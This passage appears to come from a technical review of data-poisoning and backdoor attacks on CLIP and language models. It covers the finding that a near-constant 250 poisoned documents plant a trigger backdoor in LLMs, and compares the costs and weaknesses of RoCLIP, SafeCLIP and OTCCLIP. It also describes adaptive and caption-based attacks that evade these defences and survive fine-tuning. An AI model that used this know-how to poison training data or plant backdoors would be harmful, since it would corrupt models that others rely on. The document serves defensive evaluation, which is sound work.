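The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, regardless of dataset size, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears. They trained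 each of the 24 configurations three times. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this 22-fold difference had little effect on the attack's success.

The larger models in this experiment also trained on more data, so their greater capacity to learn from a few examples could have cancelled out the dilution. To separate the effects of model size and dataset size, Souly and colleagues trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack again worked about equally well. They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. For this test, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success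 depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The backdoor slowly faded with further training on clean text alone.

These results concern text generation, and CLIP may show only part of the pattern. A rare trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so clean text doesn't contradict the planted association. An unusual patch on an image is similar, which may be why 300 backdoored pairs kept working as Carlini and Terzis added clean data. A targeted attack has no trigger, so it has to move the embedding of one deer photograph away from those of all the others, and a larger dataset contains more deer photographs. This would explain why targeted poisoning seems to need more poisoned pairs as the data grows, but it is an inference from a few experiments, none of which compared the two attacks directly over a range of dataset sizes.

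The success of an attack against a defence may also depend on how many poisoned pairs get through, rather than on their share of the dataset. Yang and colleagues ran targeted attacks against SafeCLIP at a poison rate of 0.1%. None succeeded on MSCOCO, where that rate amounts to 80 pairs, and one of 16 succeeded on CC1M, where it amounts to 1,000. The worse result on the larger dataset is consistent with the number of surviving pairs deciding the outcome, but the difference is a single image.

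At larger scale, the outcome depends heavily on how many pairs the attacker can plant. On CC3M, SafeCLIP's warm-up let through between 0.2% and 1.2% of the planted pairs, depending on how one reads the poison rate. If the same fraction gets through at 400 million pairs, an attacker who again plants 1,500 pairs gets 3 to 18 through. One who poisons 0.05% of the data, or 200,000 pairs, gets about 430 to 2,400 through, which could be enough for several targets at the level of the LAION-400M simulation. An attacker could afford to poison 200,000 pairs at the domain prices given earlier. The fraction that gets through might fall as more clean pairs outweigh the planted ones in the warm-up, or rise as the safe set takes in more of the data.

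### Measured running times

Yang and colleagues timed each step of SafeCLIP and compared it with one epoch of ordinary CLIP training on the same data.

| Step | Time, in CLIP epochs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP, unimodal warm-up epoch | 1 | 5 times |
| SafeCLIP, low-rate pass | about 1 | once |
| SafeCLIP, first scoring and mixture fit | 0.35 | once |
| SafeCLIP, epoch on the safe and risky sets | 1 | every epoch |
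| SafeCLIP, re-scoring the pairs | 0.1 | every epoch |
| RoCLIP, one epoch | 1.06 | every epoch |

They report that SafeCLIP adds 29.84% to the total training time, or 17.34% with one warm-up epoch instead of five. Both figures follow from the table if the main training lasts 32 epochs. The steps before it take 5 + 1 + 0.35 = 6.35 epochs, re-scoring takes another 3.2, and 9.55 divided by 32 is 29.84%. For a run of E epochs, the extra time is therefore

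$$\text{overhead} = 10\% + \frac{6.35}{E}$$

This comes to 23% for 48 epochs if the warm-up is added on top, and rises quickly for short runs.

On 100,000 pairs, RoCLIP's 6% increase in running time comes mostly from augmentation, and caption matching adds very little. Yang and colleagues measured 506 seconds for plain CLIP and 537 with augmentation alone. Matching against a pool of 256 captions brought the time to 538.3 seconds, and a pool of 21,845 brought it to 539.5. Memory use was about 37 GB for plain CLIP and between 39 and 40 GB for every version of RoCLIP.

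No such measurement exists for OTCCLIP. Zhang and colleagues warn that the computation required for the Sinkhorn iterations may become a limiting factor on large datasets, but they give no running time.

### Estimates for 400 million pairs

The estimates below are calculated rather than measured, by scaling the published settings to a dataset the size of OpenAI's. They assume embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers and, for SafeCLIP, 44 epochs of training after the unimodal warm-up.

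| | 1 million pairs | 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP: captions in a 2% pool | 20,000 | 8 million |
| RoCLIP: memory for the pool | 82 MB | 33 GB |
| RoCLIP: comparisons in one matching epoch | 20 billion | 3.2 quadrillion |
| OTCCLIP: transport problems in one matching epoch, 10,000 captions in the pool | 10 billion | 4 trillion |
| SafeCLIP: training examples before the first sorting | 6 million | 2.4 billion |
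| SafeCLIP: pairs re-scored each epoch (30% of the data) | 300,000 | 120 million |
| SafeCLIP: pairs re-scored over 44 epochs | 13 million | 5.3 billion |

RoCLIP's matching step scales worst. If the pool is always 2% of the dataset, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 400 times the data takes 160,000 times the comparisons. At that size, the search would need about 8 billion multiplications per image, roughly twice as many as a ResNet-50 needs to process the image. The pool would also need 33 GB of memory, nearly as much as the whole RoCLIP run on 100,000 pairs.

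A pool of fixed size avoids this, and even the smallest pool in the test on 100,000 pairs blocked every attack. With a pool of 20,000 captions, the search would take the same compute per image at 400 million pairs as on CC1M. The pool would also almost never contain one of 50 captions planted for an image, whereas a 2% pool holds one on average at any dataset size. However, a small pool would miss most rare subjects, and a larger dataset has more pairs about them.

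OTCCLIP matches each image against a fixed pool of 10,000 captions, so the computation per image stays constant as the dataset grows, but it is large. One matching epoch on 400 million images would require solving 4 trillion transport problems, each with 100 Sinkhorn iterations. The method also stores a vector for every token. At 77 tokens per caption, the usual limit for CLIP, a pool of 10,000 captions takes about 3 GB, and one of 8 million would take 2.5 TB. One remedy would be to pick the 50 or so closest captions by ordinary similarity and solve the transport problem only for those, which would cut the number of problems 200-fold. Zhang and colleagues plan to reduce the computation but have not published a way to do so. In their tests, a pool of 1,024 captions also blocked every targeted attack, which suggests that the computation can be cut tenfold without a new method.

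The compute SafeCLIP needs grows only in proportion to the data. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one ResNet-50 CLIP model for 30 epochs on CC3M, and 600 on the 15 million pairs of YFCC. That is 0.75 to 0.9 million examples per hour on one Nvidia V100, a processor released in 2017. At this speed, an epoch on 400 million pairs takes about 450 to 530 GPU-hours, and SafeCLIP's warm-up, first sorting and 44 rounds of re-scoring would add about 5,000 to 6,000. An organisation that has the 20,000 or more GPU-hours for the CLIP training itself can probably supply these too. Current models' larger image encoders would raise both figures by roughly the same proportion.

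Filtering before training takes far less compute. At the speed Huang and colleagues reported for CC3M, their detector would need between 130 and 180 GPU-hours to score 400 million pairs, not counting the first training run.

### Methods that assume dozens of epochs

All three defences spread their protection over many passes through the data, and their creators trained for between 24 and 64 epochs.

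OpenAI trained the original CLIP models for 32 epochs, which would fit this pattern. Newer models can make fewer passes because their datasets are larger. The OpenCLIP model mentioned earlier processed 44 billion examples, which would be 22 passes over a dataset of 2 billion pairs but about nine over one of 5 billion.

With nine epochs of main training, SafeCLIP's extra time rises from 30% to about 80%. The safe set grows by one percentage point per epoch, so if it started at 17.8% of the data, as on CC3M, it would reach only about 26% by the end. The model would never learn to match images with captions from nearly three quarters of the pairs. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the safe set faster, more targeted attacks succeeded. A shorter warm-up is a safer way to save time. On CC3M, the five unimodal epochs cover 15 million examples, less than 4% of one epoch on 400 million pairs. If the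 warm-up needs a certain number of training steps rather than a number of epochs, a developer could run it on a small random sample and then score the whole dataset once. The results on 100,000 to 3 million pairs don't show whether it does, because Yang and colleagues kept the number of epochs the same at every size.

RoCLIP could switch between matching and ordinary training every few thousand batches instead of every few epochs, but the effect on a planted pair would be different. Over 24 epochs, the model trains on each planted pair repeatedly, and matching interrupts the false association every second or third time. In a single pass, the model trains on each pair once, with either its planted caption or a replacement. If an attacker planted many copies of the same image, matching would still neutralise some of them, but with K = 3, two thirds of the copies would train the model as the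 attacker intended.

No one appears to have published a run of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP or OTCCLIP on more than 3 million pairs. Yang and colleagues write that RoCLIP can scale efficiently to pretraining large models, but they tested it on a million pairs because of limited computing resources. Zhang and colleagues also report their main results for datasets of up to a million pairs. A university group could run a larger test. At the speed Carlini and Terzis measured, training SafeCLIP for 30 epochs on the 15 million pairs of YFCC would take about 790 GPU-hours per model. One run could use the same number of poisoned pairs as on CC3M, and another the same share. Together they would show whether the defence holds at five times the size, and whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs determines if the attack succeeds.

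## Testing a defended model and the attacks that still succeed

None of the defences is guaranteed to work, and the published success rates were measured with other people's data, encoders and training schedules. To test a defence in a particular set-up, a developer has to train a model on deliberately poisoned data and count how often the attack succeeds. The developer then discards that model and trains the real one on the real data with the same settings.

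### How to run the test

1. Choose the targets. For targeted poisoning, pick images from outside the training data and give each a wrong class at random. Collect captions about the wrong class from the training data.
2. Choose the triggers. A patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, a warp and a phrase in the caption test more of a defence than four different patches would.
3. Fix the poison rate. Record the number of planted pairs per target, the total, and the total as a share of the dataset.
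4. Train three models on the same poisoned data for the same number of epochs: one with the full defence, one with only its augmentations, and one with neither.
5. Count the target images that each model assigns to the attacker's class. For a backdoor, do the same for test images with the trigger, leaving out images that really belong to that class.

The undefended model shows whether the attack works without a defense, and BadNet barely worked on Visual Genome. The augmentation-only model matters because augmentation alone stopped most attacks in RoCLIP's ablation. Training three ResNet-50 models on CC3M takes about 300 GPU-hours at the speed Carlini and Terzis measured.

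Measuring one success rate with 32 separate models, as Carlini and Terzis did, takes 3,200 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues argue that testing 16 targets in one model gives a success rate at least as high. This is a reasonable way to save compute, but the total amount of poison is then 16 times the amount per target.

A test on a million pairs is weak evidence about a real run on 400 million. Developers can get some evidence from the real run by planting a few harmless false pairs in its data, such as a photograph of their own garden chair captioned as a lighthouse, and checking afterwards whether the model learned them. If the defence fails in this example, the model only mislabels that chair. None of the papers that introduced RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP includes this check.

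### What 16 targets can show

If an attack has a true success rate p and the 16 outcomes are independent, the chance of no successes at all is $(1-p)^{16}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{16}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/16}=1-0.829\approx 0.17$$

A defence that stops all 16 attacks could therefore still let through about one in six attacks in general. The bounds for one or two successful attacks come from the same kind of calculation, which adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good for the defence.

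| Successes out of 16 | Reported rate | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 26% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 34% |

If an attack succeeds on none of n targets, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 5% requires 59 targets, and ruling out one above 1% requires 299. These bounds are one-sided because the test is only concerned with how high the true rate might be.

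Backdoor tests can give much more precise results, but only for one trained model with one trigger and one target class. Yang and colleagues used 300 test images, and no successes among 300 puts the upper bound on the attack's success rate at 1%. However, if chance during training decides whether a model learns the trigger, the attack will succeed on nearly all 300 images or almost none. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, models with 5 million parameters learned the trigger in some runs and not in others. Testing ten triggers with 30 images each would therefore give more information about a defence than testing one trigger with 300.

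### Higher poison rates

RoCLIP was designed for heavier poisoning than SafeCLIP was. When Yang and colleagues trained on CC1M with caption matching in every second epoch (K = 2), no targeted attacks succeeded at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. At a poison rate of 1%, 12.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with all of them on undefended CLIP.

Those rates count only the captions planted for one target, so they may understate the total amount of poison. The strongest attack used 10,000 captions per image, which is 1% of a million pairs. If this test also attacked 16 images in one model, it planted 160,000 pairs, or 16% of the data. That would exceed the 1% limit in the paper's threat model, so the strongest test may have used fewer targets. Either way, the attack used far more poison than most tests of these defences do.

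With 0.1% of the data poisoned, targeted attacks on SafeCLIP succeeded for one image out of 16 on CC1M (6.25%). BadNet never succeeded at 0.1% on CC1M or MSCOCO, or at 0.5% on MSCOCO. The results table has no entry at 0.5% for BadNet on CC1M or for targeted attacks on either dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that at 0.5% the warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

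This is expected from how the method works, since thousands of planted copies can reinforce one another. BadNet's 0% success on MSCOCO at the same poisoning rate is harder to explain. Cropping may have removed the patch from many images, or the attack may have been weak even without a defense, which can't be ruled out because Yang and colleagues give no undefended result at 0.5%. They expect that a small set of clean pairs would let SafeCLIP handle much higher poisoning rates, but they don't test this.

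An attacker would have to plant 2 million pairs to poison 0.5% of a dataset the size of LAION-400M. In a specialised dataset of 80,000 pairs, the same rate takes only 400 pairs, which one person could upload in an afternoon. Developers of small models therefore have more reason to worry about this limit. They could use RoCLIP with K = 2, which appears to tolerate more poison, if they can accept the loss of accuracy.

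### Why RoCLIP gets 0% in one paper and 56% in another

The SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP papers test RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against the same types of attack but report very different results. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack and dataset | RoCLIP, SafeCLIP paper | RoCLIP, OTCCLIP paper | SafeCLIP, SafeCLIP paper | SafeCLIP, OTCCLIP paper | OTCCLIP, OTCCLIP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
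| Targeted, CC1M | 0 | 56.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Targeted, MSCOCO | 0 | 43.75 | 0 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Targeted, Visual Genome | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Blended, CC1M | 0 | 23.7 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Blended, MSCOCO | 2.6 | 43.6 | 2 | 36.7 | 0 |
| WaNet, CC1M | 0 | 26.3 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The gap between the two papers' results for targeted attacks on CC1M is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each paper used 16 targets, the attack succeeded on none in the first paper and nine in the second. If the true success rate were the same in both, all nine successes would fall in the second paper only about once in 2,500 times.

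A different poison rate is the obvious possible explanation for the gap, but Zhang and colleagues report their rate inconsistently. They first give 0.05% for all datasets, the same as in the SafeCLIP paper. A few sentences later, they give 0.5% for targeted attacks, 5% for backdoors on MSCOCO and Visual Genome, and 0.5% for backdoors on CC1M. If the first figure is right, the poison rate explains none of the gap.

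If the second is right, it could explain much of SafeCLIP's weaker performance, because the SafeCLIP paper reports that its sorting breaks down at 0.5%. It explains less about RoCLIP, which stopped every targeted attack on CC1M at 0.5% in the RoCLIP paper's tests with K = 2. Zhang and colleagues do not say which K they used for RoCLIP, but their accuracy figures for it are those published for K = 3. With that setting, 12.5% of targeted attacks had succeeded against RoCLIP at a poison rate a hundred times lower. A high poison rate combined with K = 3 would be enough to produce 56.25%. Training RoCLIP for OTCCLIP's 32 epochs instead of 24 could also produce it, since longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison.

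The undefended results instead suggest a lower poison rate or copied figures. On CC1M, undefended CLIP has the same attack success rates in both papers for targeted poisoning (93.75%), the label-consistent attack (71.0%) and Blended (99.3%). BadNet on MSCOCO also matches, at 31.0%. The targeted poisoning match could easily be a coincidence, because 93.75% is 15 images out of 16. New training runs are unlikely to reproduce the other rates to a tenth of a percentage point, especially for BadNet on MSCOCO with a hundred times as much poison. If Zhang and colleagues took some baselines from the earlier paper and ran the rest at higher poison rates, the rows of their table do not describe the same attack.

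The implementations may differ too. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues time one epoch at 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes for OTCCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. (The earlier statement that they give no running time was wrong.) Their SafeCLIP takes three times as long as RoCLIP, while the SafeCLIP paper reports almost equal times. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to SafeCLIP training on the risky pairs twice, in original and augmented form. If their version did this and the original did not, the two papers tested different versions of SafeCLIP.

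In both papers, SafeCLIP does at least as well as RoCLIP in every row, so that ranking is more certain than any of the percentages. OTCCLIP's lead over SafeCLIP is based on one group's tests, and the poison rate in those tests is uncertain.

### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

The threat models of all three papers allow for an attacker who knows the defence and plans around it. Each paper includes at least one test of such an adaptive attack. RoCLIP's, described earlier, uses similar categories such as dog and cat.

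Yang and colleagues discuss two attacks on SafeCLIP. The first targets the unimodal training that SafeCLIP applies to risky pairs. An attacker could put a trigger on images of the target class, hoping that the image encoder groups all images with the trigger together and that a linear probe trained later associates the trigger with the class. Yang and colleagues ran this attack on CC1M with true captions and poison rates up to 0.15%. The warm-up put 94.5% of the triggered images in the risky set, and the trigger never fooled the linear probe.

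The 94.5% is not far above the base rate, since SafeCLIP initially puts 88.6% of all CC1M pairs in the risky set. A triggered image with a true caption is only about half as likely as an average pair to enter the safe set. At a poisoning rate of 0.15%, about 80 of the 1,500 planted pairs got in. Most of the protection probably came from the nearest-neighbour pool and the augmentations. Yang and colleagues don't report this attack's success rate on an undefended model, so it's unclear how strong the attack was.

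The second attack comes from semi-supervised learning. The attacker plants a series of images that gradually blend from a correctly labelled image to the target image. The model extends the label from each image to the next until it gives the target the same label.

Yang and colleagues argue that this attack can't work against SafeCLIP, but they do not test it. They say that images in the series that resemble the correctly labelled picture are harmless, and that those that resemble the target amount to a weak form of targeted poisoning, which SafeCLIP already stops. This argument treats the images one at a time, while the attack depends on the whole series. SafeCLIP also resembles semi-supervised learning in that it starts with a small trusted set and enlarges it using the model's own scores. An experiment would be much more convincing.

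The SafeCLIP paper does test attacks with several triggers, using BadNet, WaNet and Blended on MSCOCO. In the first attack, each poisoned image carries several triggers. In the second, separate groups of images carry different triggers for the same class, and in the third, each trigger has its own class. All three had a 0% success rate against SafeCLIP, but the paper gives no undefended results for them, and they may have failed without any defence. The total poison rate in the first two was only 0.05%, which is 40 pairs, or about 13 per trigger when the triggers are on separate images. In the main experiments, Blended and WaNet needed 0.15% to poison CLIP, and even then WaNet rarely worked on MSCOCO. Huang and colleagues' test on CC3M, where three triggers succeeded more than 30% of the time against SafeCLIP, is stronger evidence.

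To test OTCCLIP, Zhang and colleagues optimised the trigger patch over 100 steps to reduce the transport cost between the image and its planted caption, which is the quantity the defence uses to choose captions. The attack succeeded in 0% of cases on MSCOCO and Visual Genome, but again there is no result for an undefended model, so it may have failed because the defence resisted it or because the optimisation went badly. The attacker also needs encoders to optimise against, and those already available may judge similarity differently from the target model once it has trained for a few epochs.

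A developer could make such a test informative by also reporting how often the adaptive attack works on an undefended model and how often it gets past the step it was designed to beat, such as SafeCLIP's first sorting or OTCCLIP's choice of caption. If the attack gets past that step and still fails, that is good evidence that the rest of the defence works. None of these tests includes an attack that tries to raise the similarity of planted pairs during SafeCLIP's warm-up or to fill RoCLIP's caption pool with planted captions.

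### Attacks through the captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Xin Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) poisons training data through the captions and leaves the images unaltered. Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on a million pairs from CC3M and, separately, a million from YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they attacked 24 images with 35 captions each, or 840 pairs (0.084% of the data).

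On CC3M, the attack succeeded on 95.83% of targets without a defence (23 of 24), 70.83% with RoCLIP (17 of 24) and 64.17% with SafeCLIP. The SafeCLIP figure can't be a count out of 24, since 15 targets would be 62.5% and 16 would be 66.67%. It may be a misprint for 54.17%, which is 13 targets, but even then the attack would have succeeded on more than half. On YFCC, it succeeded on 91.67% of targets without a defence, 75% with RoCLIP and 54.17% with SafeCLIP.

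They also planted triggers in captions. A user can search a collection of images with CLIP by typing a description, and the attacker wants any description that contains the trigger to return images of a chosen class, in this case boats. One trigger was a rare word and the other an ordinary polite sentence. Hit@1 is how often an image of the attacker's class came first in the results, and it was 0.38% without an attack. The table gives all the results for CC3M. The older attack in the first column, mmPoison, pairs the target images with ordinary captions about the wrong class.

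| Training | Targeted, mmPoison | Targeted, ToxicTextCLIP | Word trigger, Hit@1 | Sentence trigger, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.5% | 95.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| CleanCLIP repair | 45.8% | 75.0% | 90.7% | 86.6% |

SafeCLIP helps most in every column, and RoCLIP hardly affects the sentence trigger. RoCLIP's text augmentation may explain why it works better against the one-word trigger, since deleting a random word can remove that trigger completely but leaves most of a sentence in place. Cropping and blurring the image don't help against either trigger.

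RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both assume that planted pairs are isolated and pull weakly and inconsistently against a mass of clean data. Ordinary captions copied from the web fit this assumption because they contain many details unrelated to the attacker's class. ToxicTextCLIP undermines it by using captions that are much more typical of that class, so they all pull the target image in the same direction.

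The attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the victim's architecture, training method or settings, so the captions were not designed to beat RoCLIP or SafeCLIP in particular. This attacker is weaker than the defence papers allow for, which makes the result more worrying.

Filters that look only at the text don't solve the problem. ONION, a defence that looks for out-of-place words, found only about 3.2% of the captions with the sentence trigger. The captions for the targeted attack read more naturally than real web captions, as measured by perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text). Yao and colleagues suggest, but don't test, checking whether each detail in a caption is visible in the picture, which resembles the first stage of CASCADE.

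A text trigger could also affect software that uses CLIP to generate pictures. With the drawing program CLIPDraw, adding the trigger sentence to a request for a cat produced an image that CLIP matched to boats rather than cats. This is only one picture, but image generators do rely on text encoders like CLIP's.

### Whether the test was fair to the defences

Yao and colleagues trained the defended models for only 10 epochs, whereas the RoCLIP paper recommends 24 and the SafeCLIP paper used 48. One could object that neither method had time to work.

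This reply is weak for RoCLIP, because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison, so a shorter run should help the defence. With K = 3, the share of matching epochs would be about the same in a 10-epoch run (3 epochs) as in a 24-epoch run (8 epochs). The choice of K matters more, and the paper does not state it. The result might have been better with K = 2.

If SafeCLIP's 10 epochs include the five of unimodal warm-up, only five remain for training on the safe and risky sets, and the safe set would grow from about 11% of the pairs to about 16%. This should protect the model by limiting how many planted pairs ever train with the CLIP loss, but it also leaves less time to correct early sorting mistakes.

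A better objection is about the learning rate. Yao and colleagues list a starting rate of 0.00005 for the models they attack, a tenth of the rate in the SafeCLIP paper. If they also used it for SafeCLIP, the warm-up would have changed the encoders much less, and the clusters that the sorting depends on would have been weaker. They report no accuracy for the defended models, so readers can't check whether the defences had trained properly.

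In the same tests, the older attack, mmPoison, succeeded on 6 of 24 targets (25%) under SafeCLIP. A targeted attack that works in much the same way succeeded on none of 16 targets in the SafeCLIP paper's experiments on CC1M. If SafeCLIP gave equal protection in both set-ups, a split like this would happen by chance about one time in 30. SafeCLIP therefore probably worked less well in these tests than in its own paper's, for reasons unrelated to the new captions.

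The 64.17% should therefore not be read as the success rate against SafeCLIP at its recommended settings. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable, because they faced the same defence under the same conditions. ToxicTextCLIP succeeded on about nine more targets out of 24 than mmPoison did, both under SafeCLIP and under RoCLIP. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, so the new captions are clearly harder to defend against. It is not known how often they would succeed against SafeCLIP with 48 epochs and a full-strength warm-up, but one training run on CC1M would answer much of the question.

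### Re-tests and attacks from 2026

*TraceGuard* (September 2026) introduces a new filter and compares it with RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and seven other defences against five attacks. The figures below appear to be the reduction in attack success, with negative values where the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The similarity filter uses CLIPScore, which uses a pretrained CLIP model to rate how well a caption fits an image.

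| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Similarity filter | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 15.4 | −75.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Targeted | 0 | 12.5 | 100 | 100 |
| mmPoison | 20.8 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| BadCLIP | 0 | 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 | 4.6 | 46.1 | −0.9 |

Taken at face value, this is the worst published result for both training defences. RoCLIP did nothing against targeted poisoning, and SafeCLIP made the patch attack much more effective. But SafeCLIP also seems to have lost most of its accuracy, with changes of −51 to −77 on four of the five attacks, whereas the original SafeCLIP paper reports a loss of about one percentage point on ImageNet. The SafeCLIP models in this comparison were probably badly trained, perhaps because the settings did not suit the data. This makes the result weaker evidence about SafeCLIP's protection, but it does suggest that the method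 is harder to use than the constant settings in the original paper imply.

The ToxicTextCLIP row contradicts the results of Yao and colleagues. RoCLIP nearly eliminated the attack here, but in their tests the attack succeeded 70.83% of the time against RoCLIP and slightly less often against SafeCLIP. TraceGuard's own filter failed against this attack, which makes the table more credible. The simple similarity filter removed a good part of it, probably because a clean model still gives a mismatched deer and truck a low similarity score, however natural the caption sounds. A developer with a trustworthy CLIP model should therefore filter by similarity even when using RoCLIP or SafeCLIP afterwards.

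Newer image attacks try to remove the mismatch between image and caption that makes planted pairs detectable. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *BadCLIP++* that earlier backdoors have two weaknesses: this visible mismatch exposes the trigger, and a small number of planted pairs has too little influence to survive later training. They report a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%. They focus mainly on evading detection and surviving continued fine-tuning, so the claim bears most directly on filtering and repair. They also offer a proof that fine-tuning on clean pairs can push a model in the same direction as the backdoor, as long as the weights stay close to their starting point. If this holds in practice, a gentle repair such as CleanCLIP's would leave the backdoor in place. The success rate is the attackers' own figure, so it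 deserves the same caution as the 0% that defenders report for their own methods.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes existing defences as largely heuristic and says they often fail against attackers who adapt. Chen and colleagues also consider current defences, including RoCLIP's caption matching, insufficient in practice, though their own method, CASCADE, competes with the ones they criticise.
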